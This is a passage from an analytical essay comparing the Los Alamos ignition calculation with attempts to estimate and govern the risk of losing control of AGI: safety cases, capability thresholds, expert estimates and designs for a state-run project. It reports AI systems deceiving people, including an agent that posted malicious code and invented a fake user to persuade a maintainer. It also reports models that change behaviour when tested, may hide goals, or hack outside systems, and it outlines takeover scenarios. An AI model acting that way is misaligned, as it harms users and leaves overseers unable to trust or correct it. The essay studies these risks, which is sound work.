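| Who assessed it? | Bethe, then Konopinski, Marvin and Teller | Brookhaven's panel, Dar and colleagues, and CERN's reviewers | NASA and the Interagency Committee |
| Did the assessors belong to the project? | Yes | Brookhaven picked its panel from universities; Dar and colleagues worked at CERN, which planned similar collisions | About half the committee did |
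| Was the argument public beforehand? | No | Yes | The plan was, but not most of its failures |
| Did anyone set a threshold? | None on record | No | Fixed quarantine periods, but no limit on the chance of a leak |
| Who could stop the work? | Oppenheimer, Groves and their superiors | The laboratories and the governments that paid for them; in principle, a court | NASA; after 1967 the regulators needed its consent |

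Secrecy was the clearest difference the war made. None of these projects fixed an acceptable probability of global catastrophe in advance, so the war does not explain why Los Alamos lacked such a threshold. The nearest thing to one is the figure of three in a million attributed to Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did give it, because Compton never corrected Buck, but when Kent asked Bethe in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Peacetime projects had deadlines too. Kennedy's target put pressure on the Interagency Committee much as the Potsdam conference did on the Trinity test.

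### Did openness improve the judgment?

Openness improved the collider arguments. Brookhaven commissioned its review because the public was worried. Kent could read the review, find a serious error about risk and get the physicists to withdraw the mistaken claim. At Los Alamos, no outsider could have pointed out the probable mistake about electron temperature.

It is harder to show that openness improved the decisions. As Kent understood it, the American government authorized RHIC partly based on the first version of the panel's paper. Public debate led the panel to change its case, but Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek approval again. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

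The Apollo case suggests that outsiders need power as well as information. The regulators knew about the vents and understood the danger. As long as they could keep the astronauts out of the country, they were able to get NASA to build an expensive laboratory that many NASA staff thought unnecessary, but after they gave up that power they could only write letters.

Kent wanted scientists to agree on acceptable limits of risk well before a dangerous experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. The timing matters because projects become harder to change as they progress. RHIC was almost ready to run when Brookhaven's panel met, and the Apollo capsule's design already relied on ventilation after landing when the committee asked for a filter. Los Alamos was warned early, but secrecy left it with almost no independent experts to consult.

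## Can the chance of losing control of an AGI be calculated in the same way?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could start from physics that everyone accepted, and so could the collider physicists after them. No comparable theory predicts how a very capable AI system will behave, so nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of an AGI the way LA-602 ruled out atmospheric ignition.

The 1946 argument depended on a known mechanism for the disaster, a conserved quantity to track, worst-case values for everything the physicists had not measured, and a safety margin in the result. AI researchers know part of the mechanism by which control of an AGI could be lost, but they have very little of the rest.

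### What the physicists had in 1946

The physicists knew how fusion would have to spread for the air to burn, but researchers can describe a loss of control only in outline. In one common account, developers reward a system in training for answers that score well, and it learns to pursue high scores, or some other goal, instead of what they intended. If it became capable enough, it might deceive people or resist being shut down to keep pursuing that goal.

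Parts of this have already happened on a small scale, which was never true of burning nitrogen. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts a case that Paul Christiano described in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who developed the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to complete a task. It then created a fake user to help persuade the software's maintainer that the code was reasonable.

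That incident fell far short of a catastrophe. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the chance that somebody deploys a misaligned system, one with goals its developers did not intend, from the harm it would then do. The physicists could use Gamow's formula to work out how steeply nitrogen fusion falls off at lower temperatures, but no formula gives the chance of such a deployment or the harm that would follow.

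LA-602 relied mainly on energy conservation, which let the physicists compare energy gains with losses without following every nucleus. The comparison applied even to ways of burning they had not thought of. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing power, which is physical, measurable and limited. But a cap on computing power limits only how many calculations a system performs, not what it achieves with them, and developers keep finding better algorithms. An AI system might also buy or steal more computing power, whereas a bomb contains only the plutonium its builders put in.

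Worst-case values are also harder to choose for AI. Nuclei cannot react more often than they meet, so the physicists had a natural upper limit for the cross section at high energies. The equivalent assumption for AI is that the system is hostile and as capable as anything could be. Such a system would always escape, so the calculation would be useful only with a tighter limit on what the system can do.

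Some researchers therefore design safeguards that should hold even if an AI system of limited ability tries to defeat them, an approach called AI control. Others have outlined how a developer might argue that these safeguards are enough for a powerful system. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated such an argument.

Developers test a system to find the upper limit of its abilities. A system that passes a test has the ability being tested, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may only have asked in the wrong way. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. He adds that people have kept finding new abilities in leading models for many months after their release.

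An AI system may also recognize that it is being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's statement that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. The measurements at Oak Ridge could be trusted to apply to a bomb because nitrogen nuclei react the same way in an accelerator as in an explosion.

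LA-602 put the safety margin at a factor of at least 1.6. Nobody has a unit for how far an AI system is from escaping control. The best substitute is a test that the system fails badly, and such tests are running out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's assessment of its own models, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to show how much margin is left.

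### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had earlier tried to estimate an upper limit on the risk from colliders, nonetheless said in The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) that AI companies "have to calculate the percentage" chance of losing control of an AGI. He hoped that if several companies calculated the risk and agreed on it, governments would find the political will for global safety rules.

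*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the Compton constant as the probability that humans lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Tegmark and three of his students named it after Arthur Compton. The name comes from Pearl Buck's doubtful figure of three in a million, which people keep misquoting. Engels and colleagues give a figure ten times too large, and The Guardian gives one nine times too small.

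Tegmark's own estimate of the chance of losing control was about 90%. It was based on a paper about whether weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. At one fixed gap in ability, the estimated success rate ranged from 9% to 52%, depending on the task. Tegmark probably took his figure from the low end of that range, where supervision fails about nine times in ten.

Treating 90% as the chance of losing control requires assuming that simplified exercises resemble the supervision of a superhuman system, that the real gap in ability would be about the same as in the paper, and that nothing else would stop the system once supervision had failed.

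The largest assumption is that the system would try to defeat its supervision. Engels and colleagues prompted their AI systems to behave deceptively, so they measured how often supervision fails when a system is trying to defeat it. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that a real superintelligence would try, the 90% estimate falls to 9%.

LA-602 also made unrealistic assumptions, but it deliberately used ones that exaggerated the danger. The assumptions behind the 90% figure err in both directions. Treating every system as hostile may overstate the risk, but a real superintelligence could be much further ahead of its supervisors than the systems in the paper were, which would increase the risk. The figure is therefore neither an upper limit nor a best estimate. Engels and colleagues present their work as a small first step and acknowledge most of these limitations.

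The proposal is still useful because a company that published such a calculation would have to show its assumptions, which would give critics much more to check than an expression of confidence. Kent could find the error in the Brookhaven panel's argument only because the panel had written down its numbers.

### Safety cases and capability thresholds

AI companies have begun to publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They are the closest thing in AI to LA-602. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes a safety case about misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an independent commentary, notes that Anthropic worked out this argument more formally than those about the report's other two dangers, automated research and chemical or biological weapons.

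The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they conceal, and that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone having noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim about misalignment, including its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones. It judges that each reason alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

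Several weak reasons can together make a strong case if a flaw in one would not undermine the others. The 1945 case against ignition met this condition, since a mistake about the bomb's temperature would not have upset the energy balance. Anthropic's reasons are less independent. A model that was good at hiding its goals could mislead the people testing it, and if earlier models had done the same, the company's experience with them would be misleading too. The limitations Anthropic lists include that models may notice tests more often than it believes and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

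Another claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning it has thought of the important ways a disaster could happen. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could not list every way the air might burn either, but any reaction they missed would still have had to conserve energy.

Anthropic has already had to correct one safety judgment because of a mistaken assumption. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic noticed the gap after eleven months and downgraded its verdict from February. This is model error, the kind of risk that Ord and colleagues wanted every safety estimate to include. The way it arose had no parallel at Los Alamos, because hot air radiates energy without human action, while many AI safeguards work only if people keep them running.

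A safety case also needs a standard for "safe enough". *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI, unlike older safety fields, has no level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Companies instead use capability thresholds, which are preset levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a system back. Testers then don't need a probability, because they only have to judge whether the system can do something.

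Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that a model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the highly specialized experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 before releasing it and concluded that the model could not replace those experts.

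Tests like these may give no warning of a sudden jump in ability, and the same problem would arise with loss of control. If abilities grow gradually, the developer has time to prepare as each model comes a little closer to the threshold, but if they jump, one model may be safely below it and the next far above. A smaller version of this problem appears in LA-602, which found that the safety factor fell quickly as the air got hotter. LA-602 could also calculate the factor at higher temperatures and show that its minimum was above 1, whereas a test of today's model provides no such curve for models that nobody has trained.

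All-or-nothing thresholds have another weakness. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay from June 2026, argues that they favour the verdict "not crossed", because a developer can point to any ability the model still lacks. It proposes warning levels below the main threshold, with triggers the company commits to before seeing the results. This would reduce the temptation to explain away partial evidence, but it would help less with a sudden jump in ability, which could pass several levels at once.

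### What the experts estimate

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe reached the wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

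Christiano, who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation that month, went further in November, telling his Toronto audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In a takeover as he defined it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. On a podcast published on 16 November, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for the board.

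The table sets these figures beside others that Axios collected in September.

| Person | Estimate | Event and period |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover within a year |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | Human extinction, no period stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome, no period stated |
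| Elon Musk | About 20% | AI catastrophe, no period stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | AI catastrophe, no period stated |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust | AI catastrophe, no period stated |

These estimates don't all cover the same event or the same period. Christiano's and Hubinger's are both 10%, but a 10% risk repeated every year would reach 65% over a decade. A takeover also wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. Some of the disagreement would probably disappear if everyone estimated the same event over the same period, but LeCun and Yampolskiy would likely still disagree under any shared definition.

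The estimates rest on general arguments and recent events, not on a shared calculation. Hinton argues that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Christiano cites how developers train AI, incidents like the one with the false user, and the speed of progress. Constantin says he changed his mind partly because AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If a takeover would require superintelligence, his two figures together imply about a 30% chance of a takeover once superintelligence exists.

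The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which assesses what scientists know about AI risks, found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. This resembles a bounding argument, since a system that lacks the necessary abilities can't cause a loss of control, whatever its goals. But the finding covers only systems that existed at the time, so it doesn't contradict Christiano, who is worried about systems that companies may build within the next few years.

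### Why 10% and a safety factor are different kinds of number

The 1.6 in LA-602 is a ratio between two rates. Any physicist who starts from the same assumptions will get the same answer, and a nitrogen cross section above 3.2 barns at the worst temperature, with everything else unchanged, would overturn it. Hubinger and Christiano, by contrast, use 10% to express a degree of belief. Two reasonable people can study the same evidence and arrive at 1% and 30%, and no single measurement would show which of them was wrong.

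Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a more formal study of the subject, does not claim to have done better. Its questions for future research include which quantitative statements anyone can make about the risk from current systems.

A guess of 10% may also combine separate judgments. Someone might believe that current safety methods have a 20% chance of failing on superhuman systems, and that catastrophe would have a 50% chance of following if they did, which gives 10% overall. If research then showed that the methods fail, their estimate would rise to 50%, and if it showed that they work, the estimate would fall to almost zero. Axios similarly observes that inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

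Such numbers are still useful, because people have to decide what to do before the evidence is complete. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should act differently from someone who puts it at one in a billion. Few passengers would board an aircraft if the manufacturer's head of safety put the chance of a crash at one in ten, even if they knew the figure was only a personal judgment.

The physicists also had to rely on personal judgment, since someone had to guess how likely their whole argument was to be wrong. But the argument was written down, and other physicists could test its assumptions one at a time. An estimate of AI catastrophe has to cover the behaviour of systems that do not exist yet and of the people who will build and use them.

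People's choices also change the risk of losing control of an AGI, whereas no decision by Oppenheimer or Groves could have changed how easily nitrogen burns. Christiano said the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

### Is the fear of AI another false alarm?

A sceptic can argue that those who now warn about AI may be repeating a mistake from 1942. In this account, some of the world's best physicists feared that their work might destroy the planet, but Teller's first calculations had left out radiation, and the danger disappeared when the physicists included it. The sceptic concludes that the fear showed only that clever people can frighten themselves with an incomplete argument.

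This objection has some merit. People who warn of an AI takeover often describe what a superintelligent system could do and say less about what might hold it back. Companies may find and correct dangerous behaviour while their systems are still weak, and other AI systems may help people resist a hostile one. If these effects are strong enough, they could prevent a takeover, much as energy lost through radiation would keep a nuclear reaction from spreading through the air. Today's estimates could then look as mistaken as the first plans for the Super. The fears of AI's builders do not settle the matter, since Teller also misjudged a weapon he was helping to build.

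But a calculation removed the fear of ignition, and nobody has produced one for AI. Bethe could add the missing effects because he knew the equations for them. No one can yet say, for example, how strongly competition between AI systems would restrain any one of them. The sceptic's account of 1942 therefore shows that a frightening argument can be wrong, but Castle Bravo showed that a reassuring one can be wrong too.

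Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, accepts that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but writes that "the point is that those in charge did not know that." He compares the last sentence of LA-602, which calls for further work, with a similar sentence in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI had concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and said that more research was needed. Häggström observes that both projects went ahead.

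Häggström wrongly treats LA-602 as a report that the project's leaders had before Trinity. Correcting this does not clearly weaken his case, since they had even less in writing in July 1945 than he supposes. A better objection is that they had good reasons for confidence. Even complete fission of the plutonium would have released far too little energy to ignite the air, and a careful outsider could have put the risk below one in 10,000. If knowing that something is safe requires stronger evidence than this, almost nobody knows that anything is safe.

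His conclusion about AI holds despite the objection. The 10% estimates are a thousand times higher than one in 10,000, and they come from people who understand the technology well. Someone who thinks the Trinity test was justified because the danger was so remote can't use the same reason to defend building a system that its own developers consider this dangerous.

Häggström gives the example of a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse. With AI nobody knows the probability, and he thinks this strengthens the duty of restraint, so developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system. AI systems have already deceived people to finish their tasks, and leading developers treat a loss of control as a serious possibility. Without these grounds for concern, a sceptic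 could convincingly reply that an unknown risk may be zero, and that a developer who had to disprove every imaginable disaster could never release anything.

### A question that returns with every system

Los Alamos had to be right about a single law of nature. Nitrogen behaves the same way in every explosion, so a sound argument about it remains sound. Larger bombs reopened the question, but Weaver and Wood eventually answered it for bombs of any size. There is no equivalent proof for AI, and each more capable system may have abilities that make the previous safety case obsolete.

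Anthropic's own assessments have changed quickly. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic gave almost the same rating to Claude Opus 4.6. The next assessment, available by April, still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models. By August the rating had risen to "low". Hubinger reviewed the first assessment internally. His estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is consistent with that assessment's rating, because the rating covered models already in use and his estimate covers everything that companies may build in the next decade.

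Small risks add up when developers take them repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from the whole of AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Engels and colleagues express the same idea as a formula. If a failure at any one stage would be permanent, then

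chance of still being in control = (1 − risk at each stage)^(number of stages)

If each stage carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below one half after seven stages. At Buck's figure of three in a million, that would take about 231,000 stages.

The formula assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. Suppose there is a 2% chance that current safety methods have a flaw that would be fatal with any powerful system, and otherwise no risk at all. The first such system would then account for nearly all of the risk, and the total would stay at 2% however many followed. If the flaw matters only above some unknown level of ability, surviving the early systems is little evidence that later ones are safe. Developers cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

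If the risks are independent, each of the 35 releases would need a risk below about 0.06% to keep the total below 2%. Häggström's count includes models from every company, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, so the industry's total risk could exceed 2% even if one developer kept the total for its own models within that limit.

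## Would a state-backed AGI project judge the risk as Los Alamos did?

No single AI company can keep the industry's total risk below 2%, because it doesn't control its competitors. A government that ran the only AGI project in its country could set one limit and apply it to every new system. The US government had similar control over the atomic bomb, yet no known wartime document sets a limit on the risk of igniting the air.

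### What governments were doing in late 2026

The idea of a second Manhattan Project has official support in the United States. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

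None of the American programmes announced since then is a project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, sounds most like one. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a programme to use AI on scientific problems, bringing 15 federal agencies together with companies, universities and the national laboratories. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the government now uses the new term even for lessons in schools. The website's statement that "America is in a race" for super intelligence and intends to win therefore need not mean more than a race in AI generally.

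On the day of that order, 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, companies that train the most advanced models should monitor them, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

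Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). It must report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the government's responsibilities (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Clayton may let the companies set up their own body to write safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

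Even so, the Force began work in October by telling companies to report incidents, as Stan (2026) describes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It then gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills that would go further and let a new regulator block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which in their view would turn the administration's current practice into law. Washington is therefore starting to supervise AGI development, though private companies still build the models.

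China's main published plans do not include an AGI project either. In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. A state-supported institute in Beijing does aim to build general AI, but it is a research centre rather than a national crash programme. Published plans are weak evidence about secret work, because a government can leave such work out of them, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project.

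### Who would make the decision

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. In Situational Awareness' *The Project*, he describes leading companies merging their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps under defence contracts, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He wants a "sane chain of command" so that no chief executive controls a weapon as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, but he leaves its design open. He does suggest that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because Congress and even the Vice President did not know about the Manhattan Project. (A few leaders of Congress did know, since Stimson needed their help to get the money.)

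Aschenbrenner imagines a decision these officials would face. Tests of the newest system are ambiguous, and waiting three months before training the next one would give the project more confidence. Then the officials receive intelligence that China has stolen the system and is racing ahead. He is confident that start-ups would handle this worse than a government, but not that a government would handle it well. He does not say how much risk should make the officials wait.

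*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but it sets out who would decide whether the project could proceed. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding powers. The project's staff would have to present a safety case to the board before and after the main training run, before using the system internally, and before giving it access to more data or equipment. Each step would need a supermajority. The President could order a halt, and any member of the technical staff could start a short one, but only the board could let the work continue.

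The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, opposes a national project. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), describes a scenario in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high, the same rating they give to private companies continuing with little regulation. They think a national project would be better at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists but would make war more likely. They would prefer that governments jointly build the means to halt AI development. Their open research questions include how a national project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous.

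Several governments could also run a project together. Aschenbrenner suggests an alliance of democracies modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent on 4 July 1945. The promise covered only the use of the bomb, so Britain had no vote on the Trinity test, which was when a bomb could first have ignited the air. An AGI alliance that copied the agreement would have the same gap, because a system could escape control during training, before anyone had decided to use it.

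A more ambitious version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This would eliminate rival projects and the race between them, but the governments that most distrust each other would have to join.

| Arrangement | Who would let the work continue? | Who else could stop it? |
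|---|---|---|
| Companies under the 2026 accord | Company executives, overseen by their boards | The White House, informally |
| Aschenbrenner's "The Project" | Officials in a government chain of command | Congress, through its control of money |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's design | An expert board, by supermajority | The President; technical staff, briefly |
| MIRI's national-project scenario | The US government | Not specified |
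| A joint project | The member governments, under rules they would have to agree | Any member with a veto |

### Reasons to expect more care

A government can stop all the AI developers it controls at once, whereas a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's own safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards in that situation. A single national project could apply the same rules for pausing to every system. It would also have no shareholders. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

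Better security would also help, because a rival that steals a system may run it without any precautions. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research which found that companies may need their own government's help to keep determined governments from stealing their models.

Another reason for hope is that the Los Alamos scientists raised the danger of ignition themselves and investigated it although nobody outside was asking. Private companies have not always done as well. According to Basu, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

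The Los Alamos case is weaker evidence than it looks of how a state-backed AGI project would judge risk. The Los Alamos scientists could settle their question with calculations, and the answer allowed everyone to continue. Nobody knows how Groves would have responded to a report that the danger was real but uncertain. The staff of an AGI project would probably raise the alarm too, but they could not settle the argument with calculations the way Bethe did.

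### Reasons to expect less

Secrecy would remove most of the critics. AI companies now publish some of their safety assessments, and outsiders find weaknesses in them, but a classified project would publish little or nothing. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that secret, military and centralized development would also destroy public trust. They propose a programme modelled on Apollo, which was civilian and public. But Apollo's openness did not make it careful about lunar microbes, because NASA could overrule people who objected.

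The project would also be very hard to stop once it had begun. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each took about 0.4% of American output a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Aschenbrenner expects a single computing cluster to cost a trillion dollars. The officials who asked Congress for the money would have promised results by a certain date, and if the project stopped, they would have to explain why they had nothing to show. That would make stopping difficult even though money already spent is no reason to take a risk.

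People running an AGI project might keep believing they were in a race after the evidence for it was gone, as Groves kept to his schedule after Germany was no longer a competitor. Announcing the project could even start the race it was meant to win. Germany never had a large bomb programme, and the Americans did not provoke one because they kept theirs secret. China would notice a public Manhattan Project for AGI, and Chessen and Martell warn that using the Manhattan Project as the model could set off a militarized race.

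This could cancel out the benefit of having fewer competitors. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity towards the rival. If merging the American companies doubled their lead, but turning AI into a military contest also doubled the enmity, the safety level would stay the same.

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks parts of the comparison, including the Manhattan Project framing, have had too little scrutiny, and that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A project meant to build AGI first would leave the government less of both. The historian Adam Tooze makes a related objection in a 2026 Caixin column, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan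 Project"). He thinks invoking Los Alamos makes the present look more orderly than it is, because AI grew out of the commercial logic of search engines and advertising.

Tooze is right about where AI came from, but a government could still take it over, so his point does not settle how such a project would behave. Gibbons's objection is more serious, because it is about the project's purpose. Groves had the power to delay Trinity but no reason to do so. A government AGI project would be better able to stop than the companies are, but probably less willing, unless its rules forced the people in charge to reconsider.

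### Setting a limit beforehand

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. She cites nuclear power as a precedent, since American regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. A meltdown would kill far fewer people than a hostile superintelligence might, so the limit for AGI should presumably be much lower.

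William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that even one in 1,000 is too high. With more than 8 billion people alive, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of over 8 million lives. That chance is also more than 300 times the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton. Yet even a one-in-1,000 limit would be very demanding today. If Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is right, the risk would have to fall a hundredfold before the project could meet that limit.

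The board would also have to say whether the limit applies to each checkpoint or to the whole project. Suppose the project built ten systems and each had to pass four checkpoints. If the board accepted a one-in-1,000 risk at every checkpoint, the total risk would be about 3.9%. To keep the total to one in 1,000, it could accept only about one in 40,000 at each checkpoint.

Nobody can measure risks that small, or yet show that an AGI project's risk is below any such number. People under pressure to continue might therefore choose an estimate that fits the limit. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to prevent this by assigning risk estimation to a separate team with no role in managing the project. But the team would still work for the same government, and *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* warns that military demand for AI is likely to lower safety thresholds. At Trinity, the project's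 own doctors raised the radiation limit for evacuation two days before the test.

Limits on what a system can do are easier to check than limits on the probability of disaster. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests testing for abilities that could cause disaster directly, such as guiding an amateur through making and releasing a biological weapon. Staff would have to report a system well before it reached the level that required a pause. If researchers could not develop reliable tests in time, she thinks that should itself be a reason to stop. This rule is better than a probability limit alone because the project could not treat ignorance of a danger as evidence of safety.

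### Making someone responsible

Nobody at Los Alamos clearly accepted the risk of ignition. An AGI project could avoid this by requiring whoever approved a training run to sign a statement of the estimated risk and the reasons for accepting it. The signature would mean that the person had seen an estimate, though it would not make the estimate any better.

It is less obvious who should sign. Aschenbrenner does not trust company executives with so much power, but Gibbons points out that the President alone can already order the use of nuclear weapons. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with this, and members of Congress have introduced bills to limit this authority. Gibbons finds the comparison with nuclear weapons useful here because the heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could harm millions of people.

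A board would spread the power to approve a system among several people. Suppose it had five members, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and each had a 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous system. If they judged independently, a simple majority would approve it about 16% of the time. Requiring four votes would cut that to about 3%. But all five would be reading the same safety case, and an error in it that misled one member might mislead the rest. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of wrongly approving the system would be 30% under any voting rule.

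Finding suitable members would also be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. The board's independence would be fragile too. The President would appoint its members with the Senate's approval, as he does for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 Trump dismissed a member of that commission whose term had not ended. A board that could stop the President's most important project would need stronger protection against dismissal.

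She gives the board authority over technical safety only and leaves strategy to other officials. This would stop those officials from outvoting a safety objection by mentioning China, although she admits that fear of a rival could still influence the board's members. The board would also not examine whether the race was real, and she proposes a separate division to track rivals' progress. The Alsos Mission did this job well in 1944, but nobody had to reconsider the bomb's schedule when its findings arrived. An AGI project would need a rule requiring officials to reconsider the decision when they received new evidence about a rival.

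### Letting outsiders in

Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 show how outside review might work. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

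OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The commentator Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, calls them "somewhat embedded", which seems fair. A delay hardly matters for most findings, but it could matter a great deal if the evaluators found a danger in a system OpenAI was about to release.

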